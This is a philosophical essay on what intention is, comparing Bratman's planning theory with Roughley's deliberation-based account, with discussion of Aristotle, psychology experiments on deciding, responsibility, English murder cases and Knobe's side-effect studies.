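The third requirement excludes a combination of attitudes, so Ruth doesn't have to ask for the morning off to satisfy it. She could instead give up her intention to see the dentist. Philosophers disagree about why the requirements bind anybody, but the requirements clearly distinguish intentions from desires. For example, Bratman wants to play basketball and finish his paper today, though he knows he can't do both. Having both desires isn't irrational, but intending to do both would be.

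Sinhababu thinks a desire and a belief about means can explain all of this. A strong desire to keep her teeth might well lead Ruth to check the bus timetable and get out of bed. That desire less obviously explains why she doesn't reopen the question on Wednesday, when her desires have shifted. A defender could add a further desire to stick to her decisions, but would still have to explain why two conflicting intentions are a fault in her when two conflicting desires are not.

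### Two targets

The second requirement has a surprising consequence, which Bratman illustrates with a video game. A player tries to guide a missile into a target. The game is difficult and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilful and hits the target in just the way he was trying to. He surely hits it intentionally. Now suppose he is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He misses target 2 but hits target 1, and again he seems to hit it intentionally.

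In the final version, the two games are linked. The player gets a reward for hitting either target, but if he is about to hit both at the same moment, the machines shut down. He knows that he can hit either target but not both. Because each is hard to hit, he reasonably decides that trying for both gives him a better chance of the reward. He does so and hits target 1.

Bratman uses the case against what he calls the Simple View, that a person who does something intentionally must intend to do it. *Contrastive Intentions* notes that this view strikes many people as obvious. It seems to follow from two platitudes, that people choose what they do intentionally and that choosing to do something involves forming an intention to do it. Bratman's argument runs:

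1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he therefore intends to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 is just the same, so he intends to hit target 2 as well.
4. He knows that he can't hit both, so these intentions break the requirement of consistency with his beliefs, and he is irrational.
5. But he isn't irrational.
6. So the Simple View is false.

A defender of the Simple View could deny the first step and say that all the player does intentionally is hit *one of the targets*. The player can intend that without inconsistency. Bratman agrees that this description is right for some similar cases. If someone aims a single gun at two targets too close together for him to pick one out, he doesn't intentionally hit the one he happens to hit. But the player follows target 1 with his left hand and target 2 with his right. He adjusts his aim at target 1 by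 watching that target, and he stops when he sees that he has hit it.

One could also deny the fourth step. Hugh McCann holds that an intention is simply a desire that guides what a person does, and that it can be reasonable to have inconsistent intentions when this is the best way to get what one wants. Bratman replies that the player only has to *try* to hit each target, and can consistently intend to try for each. McCann objects that this posits extra states that are very like intentions. We would naturally say that the player moves his left hand with the intention of hitting target 1, but Bratman has to say that "with the intention" is ambiguous here, and that the player is only endeavouring to hit it.

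Holton's solution is that the player has two *partial* intentions, each to pursue one of several alternative ways of achieving the same end. Partial intentions need not be consistent with one another in the way full intentions must. Ginet doubts that we need partial intentions. He imagines someone at a pair of double doors who knows that they open only one way but doesn't know which, so she pushes one and pulls the other. She can have a single full intention to push with one hand, pull with the other, and open the doors by one of these actions. The player's intention can have the same structure.

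Bratman seems right that the player's attitude to target 1 differs from Ruth's attitude to the dentist. Because Ruth intends to be at the surgery at ten, she rules out being anywhere else then. If the player intended in this sense to hit target 1, he would rule out hitting target 2, but he is aiming at it with his other hand. McCann can call both attitudes "intention", but he would still need to distinguish them.

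### Defining intention by what follows from it

Bratman's reply to McCann assumes that we can tell what a person intends from the role her attitude plays. He makes the same assumption when he discusses a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his sneakers. If the sneakers are a family heirloom and the runner is thinking about them as he runs, we would probably say that he wears them down intentionally. But he doesn't *intend* to wear them down. He hasn't looked for ways to do so, and he doesn't adjust his running according to how worn the soles are. By contrast, if he intends to reach the track by nine, he will look up how to get there and set out in time.

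This is functionalism about intention. Bratman explains intending by its connections with action, further reasoning and other intentions, much as Lewis explained wanting by its connections with other things. Unlike Lewis, Bratman includes norms in the functional role. According to Roughley, Bratman takes the essence of intending to lie in a structure that is partly dispositional and partly normative. The two parts are connected, because people who notice that their intentions conflict generally revise them. In the linked games the player feels no pressure to revise anything, and Bratman takes this as further evidence that the player doesn't have conflicting intentions.

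Some philosophers doubt that all forms of intention share a role in planning. If somebody unexpectedly throws Ruth a ball, she may catch it intentionally without any plan. Bratman leaves open whether she has an intention then, and concedes that his account may cover only the central cases of intentional action. In *Disjunctivism about Intending*, Levy (2021) rejects a plan-like state altogether. He holds that to act with the intention of doing something is either to do it intentionally or to fail at doing it intentionally, and that success and failure share no underlying state. This view fits the catch better than it fits Ruth's intention on Monday, because she hasn't yet succeeded or failed at what she intends to do.

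Another objection is that the definition leaves out how an intention is formed. Suppose a hypnotist put Ruth in a state that led her to check the bus timetable, turn down other engagements, revise her other plans to fit and go to the surgery on Thursday, and that kept her from reconsidering. Bratman's theory would imply that she intended to go, although she had never considered whether to. A functionalist can accept this, just as he can accept that a want implanted by a hypnotist is still a want. Because the theory doesn't depend on how a state arose, it is also easy to apply to software built on beliefs, desires and intentions. Roughley thinks the theory misses something essential. In his view, a state counts as an intention, at least in the central cases, because the person arrived at it by asking herself what to do.

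## Deliberation as the mark of intention

The idea that an intention comes from asking oneself what to do goes back to Aristotle's account of choice (*prohairesis*, which some translators render as "decision" or even "intention"). In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". He reaches this definition by ruling out other things choice might be. He rules out appetite because animals have appetites but don't choose, and because a weak-willed man acts on his appetite and against his choice. He rules out wishing because a person can wish to be immortal, or wish that a certain athlete would win, but can't choose either. He rules out opinion because some people have fairly good opinions about what to do and still choose badly.

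In Aristotle's view, people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor doesn't ask whether to heal his patient, only how. Suppose Ruth wants to keep her teeth. She works out that a dentist would save them, that she needs an appointment to see one, and that she needs to ring the surgery to get it. She can do that now, so she stops deliberating and picks up the phone. Aristotle compares this to analysing a geometrical construction, because the step she finds last is the one she takes first. If she had found that a necessary step was impossible, she would have given up the search. Aristotle adds that people have to settle some matters by looking, such as whether something is bread, or they would go on deliberating for ever.

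Bobzien (2014), in *Choice and Moral Responsibility in Nicomachean Ethics iii 1-5*, argues that by "choice" Aristotle meant a lasting desire rather than a momentary act. The desire begins with the judgement that ends deliberation and normally continues until the action is complete. Ruth is in a very similar state from Monday, when she decides to go to the dentist, until she gets there on Thursday. Bobzien also points out that people deliberate only if they believe more than one course is open to them.

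Aristotle therefore identifies choice partly by its origin, as we do with sunburn. A burn that the sun didn't cause is not sunburn, even if it looks and feels the same. Bratman's planning theory instead identifies an intention by what it does once a person has it. Roughley sides with Aristotle and calls his theory "genetic". He holds that an intention is a want that bears "the mark of deliberation".

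### Roughley's definition

According to Roughley, a person intends to do something if and only if:

1. she wants to do it, in the sense that she has the attitude "Let it be the case that I do it";
2. she doesn't regard whether to do it as something she still has to deliberate about; and
3. either (a) she has deliberated about it, and when she last did so she decided to do it, or (b) she hasn't deliberated about it, and her want to do it has been conscious and has no motivational rival.

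A want has no motivational rival if no conflicting want has as much power to move her.

Suppose Ruth's sister wonders whether to drive or take the train, and decides on the train. She wants to take it, treats the question as closed, and decided on the train when she last considered the matter, so she intends to take it. Condition (a) doesn't require taking the train to be her strongest want. She can intend to take it even if she would much rather drive, just as Ruth can intend to go to the dentist while wanting more than anything to stay at home.

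Ruth's neighbour sets her alarm for seven every night. She has never asked herself whether to, and she has no conflicting desire. If the thought of setting it has at least crossed her mind, she satisfies (b) and intends to set it. If she reaches for the clock automatically and has never consciously wanted to set it, she does neither. Bobzien gives the similar example of somebody who always puts on his left sock before his right, and may never have deliberated about it or chosen it.

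Colin is craving a cigarette and asking himself whether to go outside and have one. The craving is his strongest desire at the moment. If people intended whatever they most wanted, he would already intend to smoke. On Roughley's definition he doesn't, because he hasn't decided. Ruth likewise doesn't intend to go to her neighbour's party when she wants and expects to go but hasn't made up her mind.

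A less welcome consequence of the second clause is that if Ruth seriously asks herself on Wednesday whether to keep her appointment, she does not intend to keep it while the question is open. This seems right if she would honestly tell the surgery that she wasn't sure whether she was coming. But people often keep following a plan while they reconsider it, and Ruth might still turn down a meeting at ten on Thursday. Roughley could say that she now intends only to keep the morning free. Bratman can say, more simply, that her intention still has some of its usual effects.

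### Deciding and judging

The deliberation that Roughley requires can be minimal. When a waiter offers Ruth tea or coffee, she may wonder for a second and then think, "Tea," without listing the merits of either. It is enough that she was uncertain what to do, asked herself a question such as "What shall I do?", and ended the uncertainty. The uncertainty must also be her own. When she runs downstairs, her brain may work out where each foot should land without her noticing, but this is inference without deliberation, as *Intention, Belief and the Irreducibility Thesis* puts it.

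A person can also ask what is the case, for instance whether the river bus is faster than the market bus. That inquiry ends in a judgement, while deliberation ends in a decision. Roughley thinks that deciding to do something is different from judging that it would be best. Suppose Ruth and a friend both consider what it would be best for Ruth to do, and both conclude that she should go to the dentist. The friend has not decided anything, and Ruth may not have either. Roughley explains that people deliberate in order to produce an attitude that will control what they do, and a judgement about what is best need not control anything. On Bobzien's reading, Aristotle connected the two more closely, since he thought that the judgement that concludes deliberation produces the choice.

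Alfred Mele, in *Deciding* (2003), argues that deciding is a momentary mental action in which a person forms an intention, rather than acquiring one passively. Roughley can't accept this account because he explains intending in terms of deciding, so explaining deciding in terms of intending would be circular. He instead describes a decision, without mentioning intention, as an event in which a person comes to have the attitude "Let it be the case that I do it" and thereby stops deliberating.

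Roughley also denies that decisions are actions. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, thinks they are, but he sets out a problem for that view. While Ruth is deliberating, her motives leave open what she will decide until the moment she decides, so it is unclear how she could be controlling *what* she decides. If she had already formed an intention to decide to go, she would have had nothing left to decide.

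Roughley's definition may be circular in a second way. If people deliberate in order to produce a certain attitude, they seem to deliberate with an intention. If that intention had to come from earlier deliberation, nobody could ever begin. But Roughley can say that before Ruth starts, she only needs to *want* to settle the matter. Or he can say that she intends to deliberate without having decided to, which his definition allows.

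### Intending without deciding

Roughley describes five ways this can happen. A want may gradually become an intention, as it did for Audi's concertgoer. Someone may act from habit, like the neighbour with the alarm, or respond spontaneously to what is in front of her. She may conclude that she has good reason to do something and not make a separate decision to do it. Or she may fill in the details of something she already intends, as Ruth does when she crosses at the lights on her way to the bus.

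In *The origin of intentions* (2006), Scheer describes a driver who sees a tricycle in front of his car. He will move it, and he has nothing to decide, because it would be mad to run it over. Scheer adds that a person may come to intend to do something by gradually realising that he is obliged to do it. Roughley can accept both examples. But Scheer also claims that intentions have no beginning, end or duration. This is hard to reconcile with Ruth's case, since it seems possible to say when she began to intend to see the dentist.

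These examples make it less clear how deliberation marks intention. The neighbour has never deliberated about her alarm, so her intention can't be the result of deliberation. The connection has to be that she *could* ask herself whether to set it, but treats the question as settled.

### Before and after a decision

If closing the question matters as much as Roughley thinks, people may think differently once they have decided. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer (1987) tested this in *Thought Contents and Cognitive Functioning in Motivational versus Volitional States of Mind*. They compared a decision to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, which started a civil war, so he no longer had to consider whether to start one. They predicted that people weigh their options before deciding and think about how to carry out the decision afterward.

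In their main study, they told 82 female university students that making up a story from a set of pictures would test their creativity. Some students could choose between drab black-and-white pictures and colourful, detailed ones. The experimenter asked them to think carefully before choosing, then showed them samples of each kind. She interrupted some of them 90 seconds after the last sample, before they had chosen, and asked them to write down what they had been thinking. She let the others choose by pressing a button, then interrupted them 90 seconds later with the same request. She assigned the remaining students one of the sets, and they wrote down their thoughts either before or after learning which set they had.

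Two raters then classified the thoughts and agreed in 97 per cent of their ratings. The table gives the average number of thoughts of each kind recorded per student.

| When the student was interrupted | Weighing the two sets | How to make up the story | Unrelated thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 3.34 | 0.05 | 1.30 |
| After choosing | 0.79 | 0.30 | 2.57 |
| Before being assigned a set | 1.11 | 0.18 | 3.21 |
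| After being assigned a set | 0.84 | 0.37 | 3.60 |

Students who had chosen thought about the merits of the two sets only about a quarter as often as those who still had to choose. The rise in thoughts about how to make up the story was much smaller than this drop. It was statistically significant when Heckhausen and Gollwitzer combined the students who chose with those who didn't (0.11 before and 0.33 after). The students mostly thought about other things, such as the test they had just taken. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer suggest that the students had little to plan because they hadn't yet seen the pictures for their story.

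In another study, 64 students tried to repeat lists of five to seven short nouns, once at the start and once when the experimenter interrupted them. Those who were about to choose improved from an average of 5.13 words to 5.63, while those who had just chosen stayed about the same, at 5.22 and 5.21. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer took this to mean that people are more receptive to new information while they are deliberating. They had also expected memory to get worse among students who had chosen and were waiting for the right mood to begin, but that group's small drop was not significant. In a further experiment, high-school students did equally well at simple arithmetic before and after choosing, which makes it less likely that the students about to choose remembered more because they were more alert.

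Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Birgit Steller followed this up in *Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets* (1990). In one experiment, they found that people who hadn't yet made a decision remembered more thoughts about whether to do something and fewer about how to do it, while people who had decided showed the opposite pattern. In another, they had some people mull over an unresolved decision of their own and others plan a personal project in detail. This influenced the ideas both groups came up with in an apparently unrelated task afterwards. These results extend the earlier ones, but they aren't independent replications because they come from the same research group.

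The experiments became part of what psychologists call the Rubicon model, which divides action into choosing a goal, planning, acting and evaluating the result. Achtziger and Gollwitzer (2018), in *Motivation and Volition in the Course of Action*, call the clear boundaries between these phases the model's major innovation. But it isn't certain that the decision itself produces the changes. Roughley observes that much of the later research studied the effects of detailed planning, as the experiment with personal projects did. The 1987 studies avoid this problem because the students had only chosen. But they had also pressed a button, and the experimenter had told them the pictures they picked would soon appear. They may have stopped weighing the pictures because changing their minds no longer seemed possible. A useful follow-up would repeat the study with students who decide privately and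 can still change their minds.

The students who had no choice are more of a problem for anyone who thinks the act of deciding is what matters. Once they knew which pictures they had, they thought about how to make up the story at least as much as those who had chosen. Heckhausen and Gollwitzer concluded that people enter the later state of mind when they feel called upon to pursue a goal, whether or not they chose it. This supports Roughley's second clause, that the person must treat the question as closed, more than his third, which concerns how it came to be closed. He can say that the students with no choice had intentions of the kind described in (b), but apparently someone else can close a question for a person with much the same effect on her thinking.

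### Impulses, animals and small children

Aristotle thought that people do things on the spur of the moment voluntarily but not by choice. Roughley's account can count some of these acts as intended. If Ruth sees a friend across the road and waves, the want to wave may briefly cross her mind with no competing want, in which case she intends to wave.

Some impulsive acts are harder for Roughley to explain. Suppose Colin decides on Monday not to smoke at Friday's party. On Friday someone holds out a packet, and he takes a cigarette without deliberating. When he last deliberated, he decided against smoking, so he doesn't satisfy (a), and because he *has* deliberated, he can't satisfy (b) either. Roughley's definition therefore implies that Colin doesn't intend to smoke the cigarette, although he is looking round for a light. Roughley could reply that Colin must have deliberated for an instant,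 asking himself "Why not?" But our only reason for assuming this would be that the definition requires it. Roughley could instead follow Aristotle, who held that a weak-willed man acts with appetite but not with choice. Colin would then be smoking intentionally without intending to, much as Bratman's player hits a target intentionally without intending to hit it. This is believable if Colin just accepts a cigarette, but less so if he leaves the party, checks that he has enough money and walks to a shop to buy a packet.

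Animals raise the opposite difficulty. A hungry rat running towards food may have a want with no rival. If the want is conscious, the rat seems to satisfy (b). It also satisfies the second clause, since it never regards anything, including running, as something it still has to deliberate about. Taken literally, the definition would count the rat as intending to reach the food. Roughley avoids this by holding that only a creature able to deliberate can intend. Ruth's neighbour meets this condition because she could deliberate about what to do, even though she doesn't, but the rat can't. Bobzien reports that Aristotle went further and denied that animals and toddlers perform actions in the strict sense, because he thought that action requires a capacity to reason.

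Small children become able to wonder what to do at some point. An eighteen-month-old may drag a stool to the kitchen counter to reach the biscuits, and a planning theorist might see at least the beginnings of an intention in this, since the child wants an end and takes steps towards it. For Roughley, whether she intends to get a biscuit depends on whether she can yet wonder what to do. A three-year-old who hesitates between the slide and the swings and then runs to the slide probably has wondered, so the theory doesn't imply that intentions begin late. But if children learn to wonder what to do, then on this theory a child might drag the stool one month without intending to get a biscuit, and do exactly the same thing the next month with that intention.

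### Two people on the way to the dentist

Suppose that on Monday, Anna asks herself whether to go to the dentist on Thursday, and decides to go. Beth has never considered going, but that night the hypnotist from the objection to Bratman's theory puts her into a state with all the same effects as Anna's. The two behave alike until Thursday, and both arrive on time.

On the planning theory, both women intend to go. If intending required deliberation, only Anna would intend to go. Roughley's definition falls between these views. Beth intends to go once it has crossed her mind that she is to go on Thursday, provided that no other want rivals this one. She then intends to go in the same way that the neighbour intends to set her alarm. So Roughley and Bratman may disagree about Beth only while her want remains unconscious.

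Their disagreement is sharper if we change the story. Suppose Beth did think about it on Monday and decided to stay at home, and the hypnotist then made her forget this and put her into the new state. She decided not to go when she last deliberated, so by Roughley's definition she doesn't intend to go, even while she is sitting on the bus looking out for her stop.

A functionalist will find this hard to believe. To predict where Beth will be at ten, we need to know what state she is in, not how she got into it. Carruthers says in *The Will* that cognitive science already uses an irreducible notion of intention, often under the name "prospective memory". He also tries to explain the stability of intentions that Bratman described, and Beth's state is as stable as Anna's. Because Lewis's method covers typical causes as well as effects, functionalists can still say that intentions *typically*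 come from deliberation, and that Beth's has an unusual cause.

Roughley replies that the later effects leave something unexplained. If Anna also intended to meet a train at ten, she would be giving two incompatible answers to the question of what to do, which helps explain why she would be irrational. But Beth never gave the answer that now guides her. If a passenger asks Beth why she is going to the dentist, she may find that she has no idea. She will then have to decide whether to stay on the bus, and the plan will be her own only if she decides to stay.

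But if the two women would answer the passenger differently, they don't have all the same dispositions, and a functionalist can include this difference in the role of intention. The hypnotist could remove the difference by giving Beth a false memory of having decided to go. Roughley would then have to say that she only seems to herself to intend to go. This isn't absurd, because some states of mind depend on their history. A person with an implanted image of Rome doesn't remember Rome, however vivid the image is. But the image is a poor guide to what happened in Rome, whereas Beth's state guides her to the surgery as reliably as Anna's does. For predicting what she will do, or arranging to meet her afterwards, I think the functionalist is right to call it an intention. Beth still can't rightly say that she settled the matter herself, and Roughley thinks the concept of intention is for marking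 what people have settled themselves, because they hold one another responsible for it.

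## Intention and holding people responsible

Suppose Beth, acting under post-hypnotic suggestion, knocks an old man off balance as she pushes past him to get off the bus. He will normally resent it, but he may stop if he learns about the hypnosis. The other passengers would probably judge her differently too if they knew. Strawson (1963) mentions the plea of post-hypnotic suggestion in *Freedom and Resentment*, where he discusses what makes people resent an injury and what makes them stop. He thought philosophers could understand responsibility only by looking at such reactions.

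Strawson begins with how much people care about one another's attitudes. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes me resent him. Similarly, I am grateful for a benefit if somebody meant me to have it, but not if it was a by-product of some other plan. Strawson calls resentment and gratitude reactive attitudes, and says that they reflect a demand for some degree of goodwill. People also make this demand on behalf of others, which is why they feel indignant about injuries to strangers, and of themselves, which is why they feel guilt.

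Some excuses leave in place our demand that people show us goodwill. "He didn't mean to" and "He was pushed" show that the man who trod on my hand may have had all the goodwill I could ask for. Other pleas, such as "He's only a child", suspend the demand itself. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train the person. We can't quarrel with someone while taking this attitude to him, though we can fight him. Strawson thought we would lose ordinary human relationships if we took this attitude towards everyone, and that no theory about the causes of behaviour would make us do so.

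### Two kinds of responsibility

Gary Watson, who was much influenced by Strawson, argued in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) that making demands is only part of holding people responsible. As Neil Levy explains Watson's distinction in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an action is *attributable* to a person if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is *accountable* for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on her because of it. Watson says that to appraise attributable conduct is to appraise the person "as an adopter of ends" (quoted on the philosophy blog The Fourth Heaven, 2008).

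Watson describes someone who betrays her ideals by taking a dull, safe job. We may think her choice was cowardly and attribute the cowardice to her, but we have no right to an apology. Accountability involves another person. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson's remark that people are responsible *to* others *for* something, and argues that philosophers have neglected the people to whom we are responsible. If Colin promises to drive Ruth to the surgery and then goes off on his motorbike, Ruth can demand an explanation, even if he merely forgot. People can therefore be accountable for things they never intended.

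Attributability is more closely connected with intention, because someone who intends to do something has adopted an end. This connection may explain why the requirements on intention apply to anyone.

### What is wrong with conflicting plans

If Ruth intends to be at the surgery at ten and also to meet her sister's train at ten, and knows that she can't do both, something is wrong before she has let anybody down. On one explanation, her mistake is really about what to believe. It relies on Gilbert Harman's view that people who intend to do something believe that they will, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* illustrates with a joke about a man whose retirement is taken care of because he plans to win the lottery. Now suppose Ruth intends to see the dentist but not to ask for the morning off. She seems to believe three things:

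1. She will see the dentist.
2. She will see him only if she asks for the morning off.
3. She won't ask for the morning off.

These can't all be true, so the familiar requirement to have consistent beliefs already condemns her.

This explanation fails for anyone who intends to do something without believing he will do it, like Bratman's cyclist. If the cyclist made no plan to get to the bookstore, he would break no requirement on belief. Bratman also points out that people can be wrong about their own intentions. Suppose Ruth wrongly thinks she has made up her mind to ask for the morning off. Her beliefs fit together, but she still lacks an intention that her plan requires.

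Bratman's own explanation starts with the fact that people who keep their plans consistent generally get more of what they want. He has compared his theory to rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that have the best results overall. But a rule that is useful in general may be useless on a particular occasion, and Ruth could ask why she should follow it then. Bratman later gave an answer that applies on every occasion. A person governs her own life when her plans settle where she stands, and conflicting plans don't settle it. So if Ruth has a reason to govern her own life, she has a reason to avoid each conflict.

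Roughley makes two objections to Bratman in *The Intention-Consequential Requirements and Anchoring Attributability*, the last chapter of *Wanting and Intending*. First, the requirements apply to everyone who intends anything, including people who have no interest in governing their lives, so it isn't enough that most people have a reason to govern theirs. Second, Bratman can't avoid relying on a reason of this sort. He defines intentions partly as the states to which the requirements apply, so it would be circular for him to say that they apply because of what intentions are. Self-governance also seems to come in degrees. A single muddle about Thursday is plainly inconsistent, but it leaves Ruth's life almost as well governed as before.

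Roughley thinks the requirements do follow from what intending is. When Ruth decides to go to the dentist, he says, she takes "personal responsibility" for going. By this he means that she makes the action her own, so that there is an answer to the question of whose doing it was, not that she accepts blame if things go badly. If she has also decided to be at the station at ten, and knows that she can't be in both places, she can no longer make sense of herself as the person who will do either. Roughley says that she then becomes opaque to herself and loses her hold on her own agency. This is a fault even if she has no further aim, because she was already trying to settle what she would do.

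He adds that the reason this gives her is strict but sometimes very weak, which seems right. A man who intends a racist attack and doesn't bother to get the weapon he needs is incoherent, but his incoherence gives him almost no reason to get one.

It is less clear what it means to be opaque to oneself. Ruth may know what she intends and see that her two intentions conflict, in which case nothing about her mind is hidden from her. Roughley presumably means that neither decision can settle the matter while the other stands. Bratman could accept that, since he also thinks intentions are meant to settle things. Hugh McCann would say that the player of the linked video games intends to hit both targets, knows that he can't, and understands himself very well. So Roughley also has to show that the player doesn't have both intentions, and he can borrow Bratman's argument that the player rules nothing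 out to do so.

### Why people have a concept of intention

Ruth's neighbour is a harder case for Roughley. She sets her alarm every night without having asked herself whether to, so she hasn't taken responsibility by deciding. Roughley answers that people demand deliberation of one another. They expect a person to ask herself whether she is willing to be someone who acts on the wants that meet no resistance in her. Suppose the alarm wakes Ruth through the wall at seven every morning. If the neighbour says she has never thought about whether to set it, Ruth can reply that she should have. By treating the question as closed, the neighbour has in effect answered it, and she is answerable for that answer.

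This leads to Roughley's claim that people have a concept of intention because they need to anchor actions to agents. In his view, the concept picks out the wants that a person has made her own by deliberating, or that others can expect her to own because she could have deliberated. Bratman had denied this in 1987, writing that intention has not been "shaped by our concern" with responsibility. He thought that we ascribe intentions mainly to explain what people do, but that we assign responsibility when we call an *action* intentional. He later rejected Frederick Stoutland's view that anyone who intends to do something must be prepared to take full responsibility for it. He said that intentions have a role in practices of accountability, but one that is "not essential to what intending is".

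Roughley agrees with that last remark, but replies that accountability is only one of Watson's two kinds of responsibility, so intending could still be essentially connected with attributability. This is a fair reply to the argument about Stoutland, but it doesn't show that such a connection exists. A woman alone on an island who plans to finish a raft before the rains has nobody to answer to. She still has to stick to her plan, find the means and avoid starting projects that conflict with it, and Bratman can explain all this without mentioning responsibility. Roughley can say that the raft is her doing even if nobody asks, but this doesn't seem to explain anything about her that her planning doesn't already explain.

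The two philosophers may also be answering different questions. Bratman says what kind of state intending is, while Roughley's claim about anchoring concerns why people have a word for it. Ruth's employer wants to know what she intends in order to find a replacement for Thursday, and her sister may want to know in order to decide whether to be annoyed. Both uses are old and common, and philosophers can't easily tell by reflection alone which of them shaped the concept.

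### Aiming at a death and foreseeing one

Courts need the concept of intention to assign responsibility, and they have had trouble deciding how far it extends. Michael Barrett tried to free some friends from jail by exploding a bomb against the prison wall. The explosion killed twelve people who lived nearby, and a court convicted him of murder. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, Duff uses the case to distinguish what a person aims at from what he merely foresees. Duff's test is whether the action would have failed if the effect had not occurred. Barrett's plan would have gone just as well if nobody had died, so by this test he didn't intend the deaths, even if he was sure people would die.

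Jeremy Bentham distinguished between *directly* and *obliquely* intentional effects. An effect is directly intentional if the prospect of producing it helped move the person to act. It is obliquely intentional if he thought it likely but the prospect played no part in moving him. Bentham counted both as intention because he saw no important moral difference between them.

English judges have gone back and forth on whether foreseeing a harm amounts to intending it. In *Hyam* (1974), a woman who wanted to frighten a rival into leaving town set fire to the rival's house, and two children died. Duff reports that Lord Diplock saw no difference in law between wanting to cause such a harm and knowing that one is likely to. Lord Hailsham disagreed, partly because a surgeon may know that an operation will probably kill her patient and yet be trying to save him. But he thought that a man who blows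 up an aircraft in flight for the insurance on its cargo does intend to kill the passengers, because their deaths are inseparable from what he is trying to do. In *Moloney* (1985), the House of Lords held that foreseeing a death as probable is only evidence of intending it, but left unclear whether the same is true of foreseeing it as certain. In *Woollin* (1998), it told judges that a jury may find intention if death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant knew this.

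Duff thinks the confusion comes from looking for a single meaning. He holds that Barrett didn't *intend* to kill anyone but did kill people *intentionally*, because to say that someone did something intentionally is to hold him answerable for it. We don't hold people answerable for everything they foresee. If I cross a snowy lawn to get to the door, I know I will leave footprints, but it would be odd to say I marked the snow intentionally. It would not be odd if somebody wanted the snow left smooth, because I would then have a reason not to walk there. So on Duff's account, people bring about intentionally whatever they aim at, as well as any side effects they expect that give them a reason not to act.

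Roughley agrees that people do more than merely foresee the side effects of their actions. In *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, he describes Gill, who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. If she is minimally rational, she accepts the risk. Roughley calls acceptance another attitude of the form "Let it be the case that *p*", since Gill opts for the whole package of drunkenness and hangover. He argues that how far a bad effect is attributable to someone depends on how likely she thought it was, not on whether she aimed at it. Side effects are still tied to people through something they intended, because Gill accepts the hangover only in deciding to drink, and Barrett accepted the deaths only in deciding to blow up the wall.

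### The chairman who didn't care

In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Joshua Knobe tested how people use the word "intentionally". He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. In one version he adds that it will harm the environment, and in the other that it will help. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about that and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and the environment suffers or benefits as predicted. Knobe asked whether the chairman had intentionally harmed, or helped, the environment.

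He then gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers to take a hill. In one version, the lieutenant knows this will move them into the enemy's line of fire, and in the other, out of it. In both, he doesn't care about this effect. The table gives the percentage who said the side effect was intentional.

| Story | Bad side effect | Good side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman and environment | 82% | 23% |
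| Lieutenant and soldiers | 77% | 30% |

Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the man deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The average was 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

In 2018 a large collaboration led by Richard Klein repeated the chairman experiment with nearly 8,000 people in many countries and found a larger difference than Knobe had. Psychologists and philosophers agree much less about what explains the difference than about whether it exists.

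One suggestion is that people's desire to blame the chairman distorts their judgement of what he did. Liane Young and colleagues tested a version of this in 2006 by giving the stories to patients whose brain damage had blunted their emotional responses. The patients showed the same pattern, so strong feelings of disapproval don't seem to be necessary for it. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people say "intentionally" because "He didn't do it intentionally" sounds like an excuse. On this view, the experiment shows what people imply by the word, not what it means. Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle found some support for this kind of view in 2010. When they let people choose between several descriptions, most said that the chairman harmed the environment "knowingly", and few chose "intentionally".

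Knobe concluded that moral judgements play a part in the ordinary concept of acting intentionally. But Edouard Machery got a similar result in 2008 without a moral issue. In one of his stories, a thirsty man orders the largest smoothie and doesn't care that it now costs a dollar more. In another, he doesn't care that it comes in a commemorative cup. Nearly everyone said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, but fewer than half said he got the cup intentionally. Machery thinks people see a downside as intentional when someone accepts it for the sake of a benefit.

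Duff's 1990 account of the snow would have predicted both results. Harm to the environment is a reason against the programme and the extra dollar is a reason against the drink, but a benefit to the environment and a free cup aren't reasons against either. The chairman has to answer for the harm because he went ahead despite a reason not to, and the benefit gave him no such reason.

None of this shows that the chairman *intended* to harm the environment. In a 2004 follow-up, Knobe asked some people whether it was the chairman's intention to harm it, and fewer than a third said yes, though most of those asked whether he had harmed it "intentionally" said he had. This fits Bratman's view that a person can do something intentionally without intending it. It also suggests that studying how people use the word "intentionally" may mislead us about intentions.

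### Whether blame comes first

If people called the harm intentional only because they blamed the chairman, they couldn't justify blaming him by saying it was intentional. Duff's distinction between intending a harm and causing it intentionally avoids this circle. Whether Barrett intended the deaths depends on what would have made his plan fail, which we can find out without deciding whether to blame him. Whether he caused them intentionally depends on whether he is answerable for them. But he is answerable because he expected people to die and because their lives gave him a reason to stop, and both could be true even if nobody blamed anybody.

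Roughley's claim about the origin of the concept doesn't create a circle either. People probably have the concept of poison because they don't want to die from what they eat, but whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its chemistry. Similarly, people may have needed the concept of intention to attribute actions, but what Ruth intends depends on what she wants and has decided.

The case of the neighbour's alarm comes closer to being circular. She seems to count as intending to set it partly because others demand that she think about what she does. If so, they can't justify the demand by pointing to her intention. But every condition in Roughley's definition is still a fact about the neighbour, not about what others demand of her. The demand explains why people group her case with cases of deciding. A functionalist would group them too, because they have similar effects.

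### When children understand intention

Roughley acknowledges that part of his account is a claim about how children develop, which research could show to be false. In their second year, children talk about wants and seem to learn that other people's wants can differ from their own. In an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik (1997), an experimenter acted as if she loved raw broccoli and was disgusted by crackers, then held out her hand for food. Fourteen-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, which they liked themselves, while most of the eighteen-month-olds who responded gave her broccoli.

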